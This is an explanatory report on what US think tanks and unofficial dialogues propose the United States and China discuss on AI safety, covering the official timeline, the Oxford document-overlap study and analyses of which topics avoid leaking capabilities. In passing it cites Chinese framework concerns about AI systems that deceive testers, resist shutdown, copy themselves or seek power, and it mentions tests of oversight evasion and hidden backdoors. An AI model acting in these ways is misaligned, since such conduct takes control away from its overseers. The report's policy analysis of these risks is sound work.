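# What US think tanks and unofficial dialogues propose that the United States and China discuss on AI safety

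## What are these reports, and which talks were they written for?

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading AI systems, and some of the dangers of these systems cross borders easily. If a terrorist group uses a model to help make a pathogen, or an AI agent breaks into computers its operators never meant it to access, the harm can occur in either country, regardless of who trained the model. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent such harm, including cases where people lose control of a system altogether.

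Since 2023, think tanks (research organisations that try to inform or influence policy), university groups and private dialogues have published lists of AI safety topics that Washington and Beijing could usefully discuss. Choosing topics is hard because an expert who explains how to test a model for dangerous abilities may help the other side build them. Either government may also suspect that its rival wants talks mainly to slow it down. These groups therefore look largely for subjects that matter to both countries and that officials could discuss without giving much away.

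### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial talks between private experts from two countries, typically scholars, retired officials and people from industry, who cannot commit their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, some serving officials join the private experts but attend in a private capacity, so what they say is not their government's position. The American diplomat Joseph Montville used the phrase "track two" in print in 1981, but Soviet and Western scientists had been unofficially discussing nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences since 1957.

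Governments may leave the early work on an important subject to people who cannot sign agreements, mostly because official talks are riskier and take more preparation. An official who raises a topic reveals that her government cares about it, and whatever she offers becomes the starting point for the next round. Several agencies usually have to clear the offer first. A professor can raise the same idea at a two-day meeting and find out that the other side strongly opposes it, with little harm to anyone. On AI, foreign ministries would also need outside experts' help anyway, because much of the knowledge about how models behave is in companies and universities.

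The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing run an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security. By early 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams had been meeting in neutral countries for five years, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. The meetings continued through a change of US administration and a pandemic. The teams deliberately kept the talks quiet, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to discuss the same questions directly.

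Those teams also agreed that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents affirmed much the same thing in November 2024. The dialogue's organisers may deserve some of the credit, but the United States had already written the principle into its nuclear policy in 2022, and it is hard to tell from outside how much the unofficial talks influenced Beijing.

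A weakness of Track II is that governments may ignore sensible proposals the experts agree on. "Unofficial" also means different things in the two countries. CISS's founding head, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister, and a Chinese scholar who meets Americans to discuss national security is unlikely to say much that Beijing would not tolerate. This probably limits candour, but it also makes it more likely that what Americans hear resembles what Chinese officials think. In Track 1.5 talks, officials hear the arguments in person, but the conversation is probably more guarded.

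### The institutions

Six bodies, or pairs of bodies, supply most of the proposals.

| Institution | Kind of body | What it contributes | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government | Proposed topics and priorities for talks | US officials |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Washington think tank for defence and national security | Proposed topics, seen from a security angle | US officials and legislators |
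| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Foreign-policy think tank with a research programme on Chinese AI policy | Proposed topics and priorities for talks | Policymakers, chiefly American |
| Brookings with Tsinghua CISS | Think tank and university centre that jointly run a Track II dialogue | A glossary of AI terms, begun in 2024, and advice on the official agenda | Both governments, and the public |
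| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Research group at the University of Oxford | A comparison of US and Chinese documents that grades how far they overlap | Officials and organisers of dialogues |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | Think tank devoted to AI policy | Guidance on what experts can discuss without leaking sensitive information | People who run or attend unofficial dialogues |

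Only one of these bodies, CISS, is Chinese. Otherwise, the reports get Chinese views secondhand, from documents that Western researchers have read or from what Chinese participants told them. When an American think tank calls a topic "feasible", it is making a guess about Beijing's position, sometimes a well-informed one.

The intended reader also affects what a report proposes. Advice to US officials tends to start from what the United States can safely say, whereas a jointly run dialogue has to produce something both sides can endorse. When two lists differ, the intended reader is one of the first things to check.

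### The official timeline, 2023–2026

On 15 November 2023, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California and endorsed a US–China dialogue on AI. Officials held the first session six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two governments never held a second session. They did reach one understanding that year, when Biden and Xi met in Peru in November and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

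Every list of topics drafted between then and the spring of 2026 was therefore meant for a channel that had met once or for one that did not yet exist. This may be why so much of the advice is about where to begin.

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and in Beijing in May 2026 he and Xi agreed to open an AI dialogue. Its first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side opposite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, and that the announcement mentioned AI in one sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism",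 which does not rule out the earlier talks in Geneva.

Security and foreign-policy officials ran the Geneva meeting, but trade negotiators run the current talks. This has some advantages. He Lifeng and Bessent know each other, and the New York meeting was already the eighth round of their trade consultations, so AI now has a regular slot that the Geneva process never had. But AI safety could become one more thing to bargain over, alongside farm purchases and chips. Think tanks that wrote for security officials may also find it harder to get their advice to the negotiators.

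Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing has not used that name in its own statements. The fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and includes promises of another exchange by November and a channel for incidents.

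Beijing described the same talks more modestly. On 28 September, a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue "and other channels", but that the United Nations should be the main channel for global governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

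The two leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains nothing else about AI. In remarks at the summit, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

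Journalists contrasted the two positions, as in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two leaders do differ on worldwide rules. Trump objected to global regulation, while Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), which cites Xinhua. The gap looks smaller on talks between the two countries. In his sentence from their meeting, Xi asked only for bilateral coordination. The same day, Trump told Fox News that both men want AI regulation for safety purposes and would work together on reasonable rules, though he did not say which ones, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

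There is little written record of what happened in Shenzhen. The Chinese account contains no specific safety mechanism, and Washington had not yet published an account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared shortly after the talks. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, so for now his remark is the only source for it.

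On the Monday before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that the two sides might want to begin with something easy.

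The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments set a second working session for 27 November, again within the trade framework, and that their teams had gone through several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. The leaders are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Florida on 14–15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, as Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce as the unfinished business for that meeting, but not AI.

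### The stated agenda

Bessent gave the most specific official description of the dialogue on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarizes his main points. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

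Testing is the most concrete item here and perhaps the most awkward. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, often focused on dangerous abilities. "Best practices" could cover anything from a common format for reporting results to the test questions themselves. Most governments would happily share the format, but they would be more reluctant to share the questions, because a good test for a weapons-related skill has to contain some knowledge of that skill.

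The phrase about human judgment comes closest to Xi's language and is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that a commander approves a strike, or that engineers can still correct and shut down a system more capable than they are. These are different problems with different experts, and two delegations could agree on the phrase for years without noticing which problem the other meant.

Bessent's "shared risks" are vaguer still, since the reported remarks name none. Brookings was more specific in 2024, when it urged the governments to examine "areas of mutual vulnerability" such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, and AI help in making dangerous pathogens. Bessent brought up cyberattacks in his CNBC interview after Shenzhen, but as a complaint about Chinese models rather than a shared problem. He said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against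 "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

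## Where do US and Chinese documents already agree, according to the Oxford study?

Bessent did not name the risks that the two countries share, but both governments have published a good deal about the AI risks that worry them. Eight researchers compared these documents to look for common ground before any talks, and published their study in two versions. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, is a policy paper for officials that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published on 20 January 2025. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, is the peer-reviewed version, which appeared that June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

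The Oxford researchers chose overlap as their main guide to the topics on which talks could make progress. Overlap is the degree to which American and Chinese documents show the same understanding of a risk or of a way to govern AI. If officials from both countries already understand a danger in the same way, they do not have to spend a meeting persuading each other that it exists.

### From documents to grades

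The researchers collected 44 primary documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, technical standards and companies' own rules for governing AI. They read them in the original languages, which matters because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A translator who has to choose one can introduce an agreement or disagreement that isn't in the original.

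They then went through the documents line by line and labelled each relevant passage with the risk or governance method it described. They adapted the labels from the taxonomy of AGORA (the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive), a collection of AI laws and policies that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintains. AGORA has categories for risks, such as bias or poor reliability, and for governance methods, such as audits or disclosure rules. With common labels, a researcher can check whether a sentence in a Chinese technical standard and one in a White House order are about the same thing.

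The Oxford study drew 430 quotations from the documents, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Chinese documents supplied about eight quotations each on average and American documents between 13 and 14, so the American half of the comparison relies on fewer documents.

Finally, the researchers compared the Chinese and American quotations under each label and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. The grade is a judgement about meaning, and nobody could calculate it from the number of quotations alone. These are the main results:

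| Topic | Kind | What it refers to | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited user transparency | Risk | People cannot tell that an AI system is affecting them, or how | Strong |
| Poor reliability | Risk | A system gives wrong or inconsistent results | Strong |
| Using AI for safety | Governance method | AI tools that help to find or reduce risks | Strong |
| Convening stakeholders | Governance method | Bringing officials, companies and researchers together | Strong |
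| Dangerous capabilities | Risk | A model can help people do serious harm, for example with weapons | Moderate |
| Cybersecurity | Risk | Attacks on AI systems, or attacks that use them | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Governance method | Structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do | Moderate |
| External auditing | Governance method | Outsiders check a developer's systems or procedures | Moderate |
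| Privacy | Risk | Misuse or exposure of personal data | Weak |

The strong grades went to fairly uncontroversial subjects, such as reliable AI and convening stakeholders, which nearly all governments support. Agreement this general can disappear once someone asks for details. Both countries want to bring people together to discuss AI, for instance, but *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper on the website of Sandia National Laboratories, lists the role of bodies such as the United Nations among the points on which American and Chinese policy statements differ. Officials from both countries could therefore endorse convening stakeholders while having different meetings in mind.

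Privacy gets a weak grade even though both governments talk about it often. One likely reason is that the two legal systems approach it so differently. China's national law on personal information, in force since 2021, binds companies much more tightly than it binds the state. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and Americans often think of privacy as protection from the government. A dialogue on privacy would probably soon turn to state surveillance.

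### A worked example: chemical and biological weapons

The Chinese documents treat chemical and biological weapons as a kind of "dangerous content". Regulators set out what a model must not produce, including instructions for making a poison or a pathogen. American officials were more concerned with whether a model lets attackers do something they could not have done before. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI singled out models that could make it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire such weapons.

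Both groups of quotations are about models helping with weapons, so the researchers compared them under dangerous capabilities. They rated the two concerns as moderately similar, because the writers fear the same outcome but disagree about what makes a model dangerous.

The difference would affect how engineers test a model. An engineer who thinks of weapons as dangerous content checks whether the model refuses to print forbidden text, while one who thinks about added capability measures whether untrained people get further with the model than with a search engine. A model might refuse every question that names a nerve agent and still help a beginner fix a laboratory procedure whose purpose nobody mentions. Two delegations could therefore each report that their models had passed a weapons test when the tests had measured different things.

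One Chinese text came closer to the American view for a while. TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, mentioned in a standard for generative AI services that people could use such systems to make biological or chemical weapons. A later version left this out. It is hard to know why from outside, but officials may have lost interest in the risk, or the drafters may have decided that a general warning did not belong in a standard made up of checkable requirements. Either way, the deletion counts against a higher grade. It also suggests the evidence was thin, since one passage in one version of a standard could matter this much.

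### What the researchers recommend

The policy paper contains four recommendations, each with its own participants:

- The two governments should strengthen their official talks on matters of national security, such as evaluating models for dangerous capabilities and keeping those capabilities from non-state actors.
- Governments and companies should discuss technical standards for reliability, robustness (whether a system keeps working when conditions change or someone tries to trick it) and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.
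- International industry groups should bring in Chinese companies, or set up a separate dialogue with them, particularly on content provenance. This means ways of showing where an image, video or text came from and whether AI made it.
- Track II dialogues should take up new approaches to safety and governance, especially where the two countries may already share some ground.

Werner (2025) summarised some of the detail for an AI auditing company in *Report Highlights Opportunities for U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Governance*. Officials could try to agree on critical thresholds or red lines for AI systems. Industry talks could run through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a technical standard for labelling the origin of media. Suggestions for Track II include model registration schemes and safety tests that AI systems carry out themselves.

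These recommendations depend only partly on the grades. Reliability and the use of AI for safety had strong overlap, and both are on the list. But Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments' own talks concentrate on dangerous capabilities and evaluations, where the overlap was only moderate. They also considered how important each topic is and whether it suits officials, and they set aside topics that were too sensitive or too closely linked to existing tensions. This seems sensible, since a topic like user transparency is unlikely to warrant a summit, but it means that overlap influenced the choice of topics less than the method suggests.

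The two versions differ mainly in emphasis. The policy paper has "safety" in its title, sorts its advice by diplomatic track and starts with national security. The conference paper replaces "safety" with "risks" and explains the method more fully, and its abstract starts with transparency and reliability and ends with "responsible AI development". Someone who read only the policy paper's summary would conclude that talks should begin with dangerous capabilities, while someone who read only the conference abstract could easily conclude that they should begin with transparency. The difference is probably mostly because the policy paper was written for officials and the conference paper for academics.

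### How far to trust the grades

Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure inter-coder reliability, which is how consistently two people who label the same text separately arrive at the same label. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two readers gave the same grade to 60 per cent of topics, and guessing among three grades would have matched a third of the time, kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, would be (0.60 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.4. Most researchers would call that only fair. The figure for this study is unknown. The topic labels are probably reliable enough, because a sentence about privacy is usually easy to recognise. The line between moderate and strong overlap is more doubtful. Another careful team might have called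 dangerous capabilities a strong overlap, because both countries want to keep weapons from terrorists.

The American evidence is also lopsided, with 161 of the 189 quotations (85 per cent) coming from executive branch documents. Companies build the models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies on dangerous capabilities by April 2024, the date of the document set. The executive branch is also the part of the American system that changes most abruptly. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, a prominent document in the set, on 20 January 2025, the day the policy paper came out.

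The researchers answer that US policy is largely continuous from one administration to the next, so the loss of the order matters less than it might seem. US documents since then support this view on some topics and contradict it on others.

The support is clearest on dangerous capabilities. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, and to invest in research on robustness. In June 2026 it issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS describes these as placing AI safety firmly within a national security framework. Most of what US officials wrote about weapons in 2023 is still consistent with the US position in 2026.

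She might find their views on working with other countries harder to recognise. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, published in China Focus at the University of California San Diego, points out that the Action Plan also directs agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It also argues that the renaming of "safety" institutions reflects a change of purpose, because "safety" implies a vulnerability both countries share, while "security" implies an advantage for one of them. That may read too much into a name, since the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which contains neither word. But in 2025 the centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so American officials were using evaluations, one of the study's moderate topics, partly to warn people off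 Chinese products.

The Action Plan also recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main framework for managing AI risk. American policy has therefore stayed largely the same on weapons and testing but changed on social harms and international forums.

### What China has written since

Chinese policy has changed at least as much, mostly in ways that would raise the grades. TC260 released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, four months before the policy paper appeared but too late to be among the documents it covered. It issued a second version in September 2025 and a third on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260 prepared the third version under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, so it is a good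 guide to official thinking, although it is not a law.

In the second version, TC260 warned that AI could lower the barriers to developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, an argument that was mainly American in 2024. A team that repeated the worked example today would have good reason to consider a strong grade.

The change on loss of control is larger. Siddiqui and colleagues found little in the 2024 documents about AI systems that acquire resources, copy themselves or seek power. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, October 2025) describes growing concern in the second framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Chinese officials now write about systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*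 (2026), TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many such statements. MIRI is an American group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, so it has an incentive to choose the most encouraging quotations. Some come from scientists and academics, but many are official, including Xi's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and TC260's discussion of models that deceive testers or resist being shut down.

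The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for AI agents in May 2026, and that officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, told reporters that experts in both countries largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". This is close to the Oxford study's finding about weapons.

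A study of statements by experts and officials could have caught this convergence earlier, because policy documents tend to lag behind the people who advise their authors. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) gathers such statements, including joint ones, instead of coding policy documents. It includes a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track II meetings of scientists, warning that misuse and loss of control could have catastrophic consequences. Chinese and American scientists had signed that statement well before Chinese standards-writers took up the subject in earnest.

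The Chinese list has also grown to include risks that no American official would adopt. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares the third framework with the risks that the US Congress has been debating. It finds that the Chinese list covers the catastrophic risks debated in Congress and adds threats to national ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. It also finds that TC260 classes supply-chain cuts caused by some countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI.

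That last item could cause trouble in talks, because a Chinese negotiator can cite his own side's framework to raise American chip controls as an AI safety issue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* instead recommends handling export controls in a separate process and limiting the safety talks to narrowly defined technical problems. Its short list of model risks includes cyberattacks, help with weapons, and reliability problems such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). All of these were in the moderate or strong rows in 2024.

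### Does agreement on paper lead to useful talks?

The Geneva talks of May 2024 are a rough test of whether overlap between documents is enough to make talks productive. They took place a few weeks after the date of the document set, so each government's written positions were nearly the same as those the researchers graded. The talks led to only one session of complaints, which suggests that overlap is not enough. A commentary in Project Syndicate that August attributed this to the breadth of the subject and the distance between the two governments' goals, and recommended many small bargains instead of one large one.

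The delegations also seem to have come for different reasons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, a little like earlier climate dialogues, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing national security risks. The one AI understanding the two governments reached in 2024, on human control over nuclear weapons, matched none of the four recommendations.

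One meeting is not much evidence, and the 2026 talks match the study's recommendations more closely. The new official dialogue's stated scope includes non-state actors, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Bessent also expects the two sides to exchange practices for testing models. The study recommends both subjects for official talks. Chinese experts have arrived at a similar list. In the Chinese text of its commentary, Tsinghua CISS calls preventing misuse the area most likely to bring early results, and says cyberattacks and biological misuse are the natural places to start. It also suggests making the two countries' watermarking and provenance systems work together.

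But these successes are on topics where the documents overlap moderately and each country is exposed to harm that starts in the other. User transparency is different, since a hospital in Ohio can tell its patients when it uses AI regardless of what Chinese hospitals do. Shared exposure to harm may well be a better guide to productive talks than shared wording, but the documents do not measure it directly.

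High overlap can count against a topic, because if both sides already agree, there may be little left to discuss beyond a joint statement that changes nothing. A conversation could do more good where they misunderstand each other, as they might over what a weapons test shows. Easy topics do build habits and trust, and an official takes less risk in raising a subject when she can cite her own government's documents. These are decent reasons to put one or two high-overlap topics on an early agenda, but much weaker reasons to fill the agenda with them.

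A method that relies on existing documents can also miss topics suited to unofficial talks. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) notes that the long-running Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has been able to explore questions before governments had fully developed their positions, and on such questions there may be no documents to compare. The Oxford researchers allow for this in part by reserving new approaches for Track II (unofficial) talks, though even there they prefer approaches where common ground may already exist.

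Some obstacles to talks are unrelated to the choice of topic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security and diplomatic coordination. Even if the two sides agreed completely on evaluations, they would still have to decide who should attend. Tsinghua CISS considers the main obstacles political and asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. The United States tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen talks.

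ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* takes another approach, asking people who have negotiated with the other side about twelve possible topics, some of them from the Oxford study. Even negotiators who are confident of progress have to consider what their own side would give away by talking. Werner notes that the policy paper raises this problem with evaluations, because exchanging testing methods could expose sensitive technology.

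## Which topics can be discussed without giving away secrets or capabilities?

Werner's worry about evaluations applies to much of AI safety, and three groups of Western researchers have tried to work out which topics avoid it. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) is guidance on unofficial dialogues, written for IAPS. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is a short commentary for US policymakers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers joint technical research.

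These groups are not fully independent. The 2025 paper has 22 authors, including the Oxford overlap study's lead author, two people from RAND and one from IAPS, so where the three agree, they may partly be repeating each other. All three also work from Western institutions, so they mostly treat as sensitive what a Western government would want to protect.

### What a conversation could give away

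Guest and Williams distinguish two dangers. *Proliferation* means spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. A dual-use capability can serve good or bad ends. For example, an AI that is good at writing software can also write software for cyberattacks. *Unintended capabilities disclosure* means revealing how good a country's offensive or dual-use AI is when its government doesn't want that known.

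An engineer who explains an unpublished training method at a meeting risks proliferation. If she lets slip that her company's unreleased model can break into computers unaided, she hasn't taught anyone how to build such a model, but the other side learns that one exists. Knowing this, it could invest in defences or act more boldly. It could also learn of a weakness to attack, for example that the AI running some piece of infrastructure is easy to fool.

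People can reveal secrets or capabilities on purpose, hoping to build trust, or by accident, because some subjects are hard to discuss without revealing them. Guest and Williams give the example of which research areas a country is investing in. They exclude information that a government chooses to release, since governments have often released information to calm a rival.

It is less clear whether disclosure makes an AI race more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of such races, which give different results. More information about rivals increases the danger in the older model, but in the newer one it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a country's chance of winning. A leak could also help if a government is racing harder than it needs to because it overestimates its rival. Guest and Williams therefore rest their case mainly on national security. They leave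 out the risk that spies will target people who attend dialogues, which may be at least as serious as anything on the agenda.

Bucknall and colleagues need a longer list of dangers, because people who do research together share more than conversation. They consider four:

- The research could advance the global frontier, making AI everywhere more capable in ways that may be harmful.
- It could help a rival catch up with the country that leads.
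- It could expose sensitive information about other technology. Researchers who want to estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, need to know that infrastructure in detail.
- It could give a partner opportunities to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way to get in or to cheat) in software that both sides use.

This list usefully separates two kinds of proliferation, helping a rival catch up and advancing the frontier, which countries will care about differently. A country that is behind has little reason to fear helping its rival catch up, while a country that fears dangerous AI in general may not want to advance the frontier even by working alone. But the list has no separate entry for revealing how good one's own AI is, which is one of the two risks that worried Guest and Williams.

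### How safety research can make AI more capable

A capability externality is a gain in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety research. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that get better ratings. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful to its owner. RAND adds that RLHF works for any set of values, so a developer can use it to promote freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology.

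Tests can have the same side effect. RAND warns that a test of offensive cyber skill could help train that skill into a model, because a developer can use the test's tasks as training exercises and its scoring method to reward the model for each success. Bucknall and colleagues describe a milder case. Evaluators want to see the best a model can do, and researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks. Some developers now include that instruction in the standing directions for their reasoning models.

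The side effects of interpretability research are harder to predict. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, largely to find evidence that it is safe enough for its intended use. RAND notes that a few of their discoveries have inspired new designs that make models more efficient without making them safer. Guest and Williams mention one discovery that seems to have helped models handle longer texts. RAND thinks such gains matter especially in China, where US export controls limit developers' access to advanced chips.

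RAND's broadest argument is that safer AI could itself make China a stronger competitor, even if cooperation had no side effects. Seatbelts and brakes protect drivers, but they also let people drive faster. Similarly, if Chinese organisations had AI that was more reliable and easier to control, they would be more likely to use it in weapons and safety-critical civilian systems. China might also rely on systems that were somewhat safer but still unreliable, and a failure could start a military crisis or cause an accident that spread beyond its borders.

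The United States faced a similar question with permissive action links (PALs), devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s but did not share the technology with Pakistan. US officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them, which would raise the overall risk.

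This argument seems hard to limit to technical talks. RAND concedes that talks on non-technical topics could have the same effect, and so could any safety improvement that Chinese researchers make by themselves. The argument also depends on poor safety holding Chinese organisations back, which doesn't seem to be happening in the commercial market. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Z.ai had released the model anyway. Armed forces and power companies, the buyers RAND has in mind, may be more careful, but there is little public evidence either way.

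*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the same locks to argue for more sharing. No state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so every state has a reason to spread solutions to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The disagreement comes partly from which danger people have in mind. Someone who mainly fears that an AI system will escape human control should want China's safety measures to be as good as possible, while someone who mainly fears what the Chinese government will do with a well-controlled system has much less reason to help.

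Alignment research may also be harder to share than early permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, these devices were simple enough for American officials to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a historical study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing secrets. Many alignment methods are probably more like the complex technology, because an engineer has to fit them to a particular model.

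RAND notes that American and Soviet experts already had a record of engagement when the United States shared PALs. American experts had no such record with their counterparts in China and Pakistan, which made sharing PALs with those countries harder even though circumstances favoured it. RAND therefore wants American experts to start meeting Chinese experts now and to avoid technical detail, even if the meetings only restate what both sides already believe.

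### Which topics pass?

Guest and Williams are less restrictive. They group their suitable topics under seven themes and warn about what could still leak from each:

| Theme | Suitable topics | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Governance by AI developers | Lessons from particular practices, such as risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits and red teaming (another name for adversarial testing); new practices; whole frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A company that starts testing for a danger may seem to have a model that poses it |
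| National governance | Lessons from regulation; which risks a country can handle alone | Talk about the most urgent risks may draw on unreleased models |
| International governance | Which risks need joint action; new institutions or agreements; red lines | Evidence from unreleased models would improve the discussion but reveal what they can do |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Norms on what researchers publish; joint bodies like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons; ways to share AI's benefits safely | Details of how companies protect their models |
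| Safety risks in detail | How accidents or misuse could become catastrophic; what new research implies | Dwelling on one danger may suggest a new capability |
| Technical safety methods | Multi-agent safety; power aversion; anomaly detection | Methods tied to one system may reveal details of it |
| Evaluations | Rules for rigorous tests; technical detail on tests of whether a model can evade human oversight | Methods may help others build better AI agents, or show how advanced a model is |

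Experts can discuss most of these topics using only public information, so they don't have to reveal secrets or capabilities. This limits what the talks can achieve, and Guest and Williams admit that several of the discussions would be more productive with evidence from unreleased systems. But experts can still use published work to test each other's claims about risk. Each side also learns what the other takes seriously, so neither has to assume that its rival is reckless out of ignorance.

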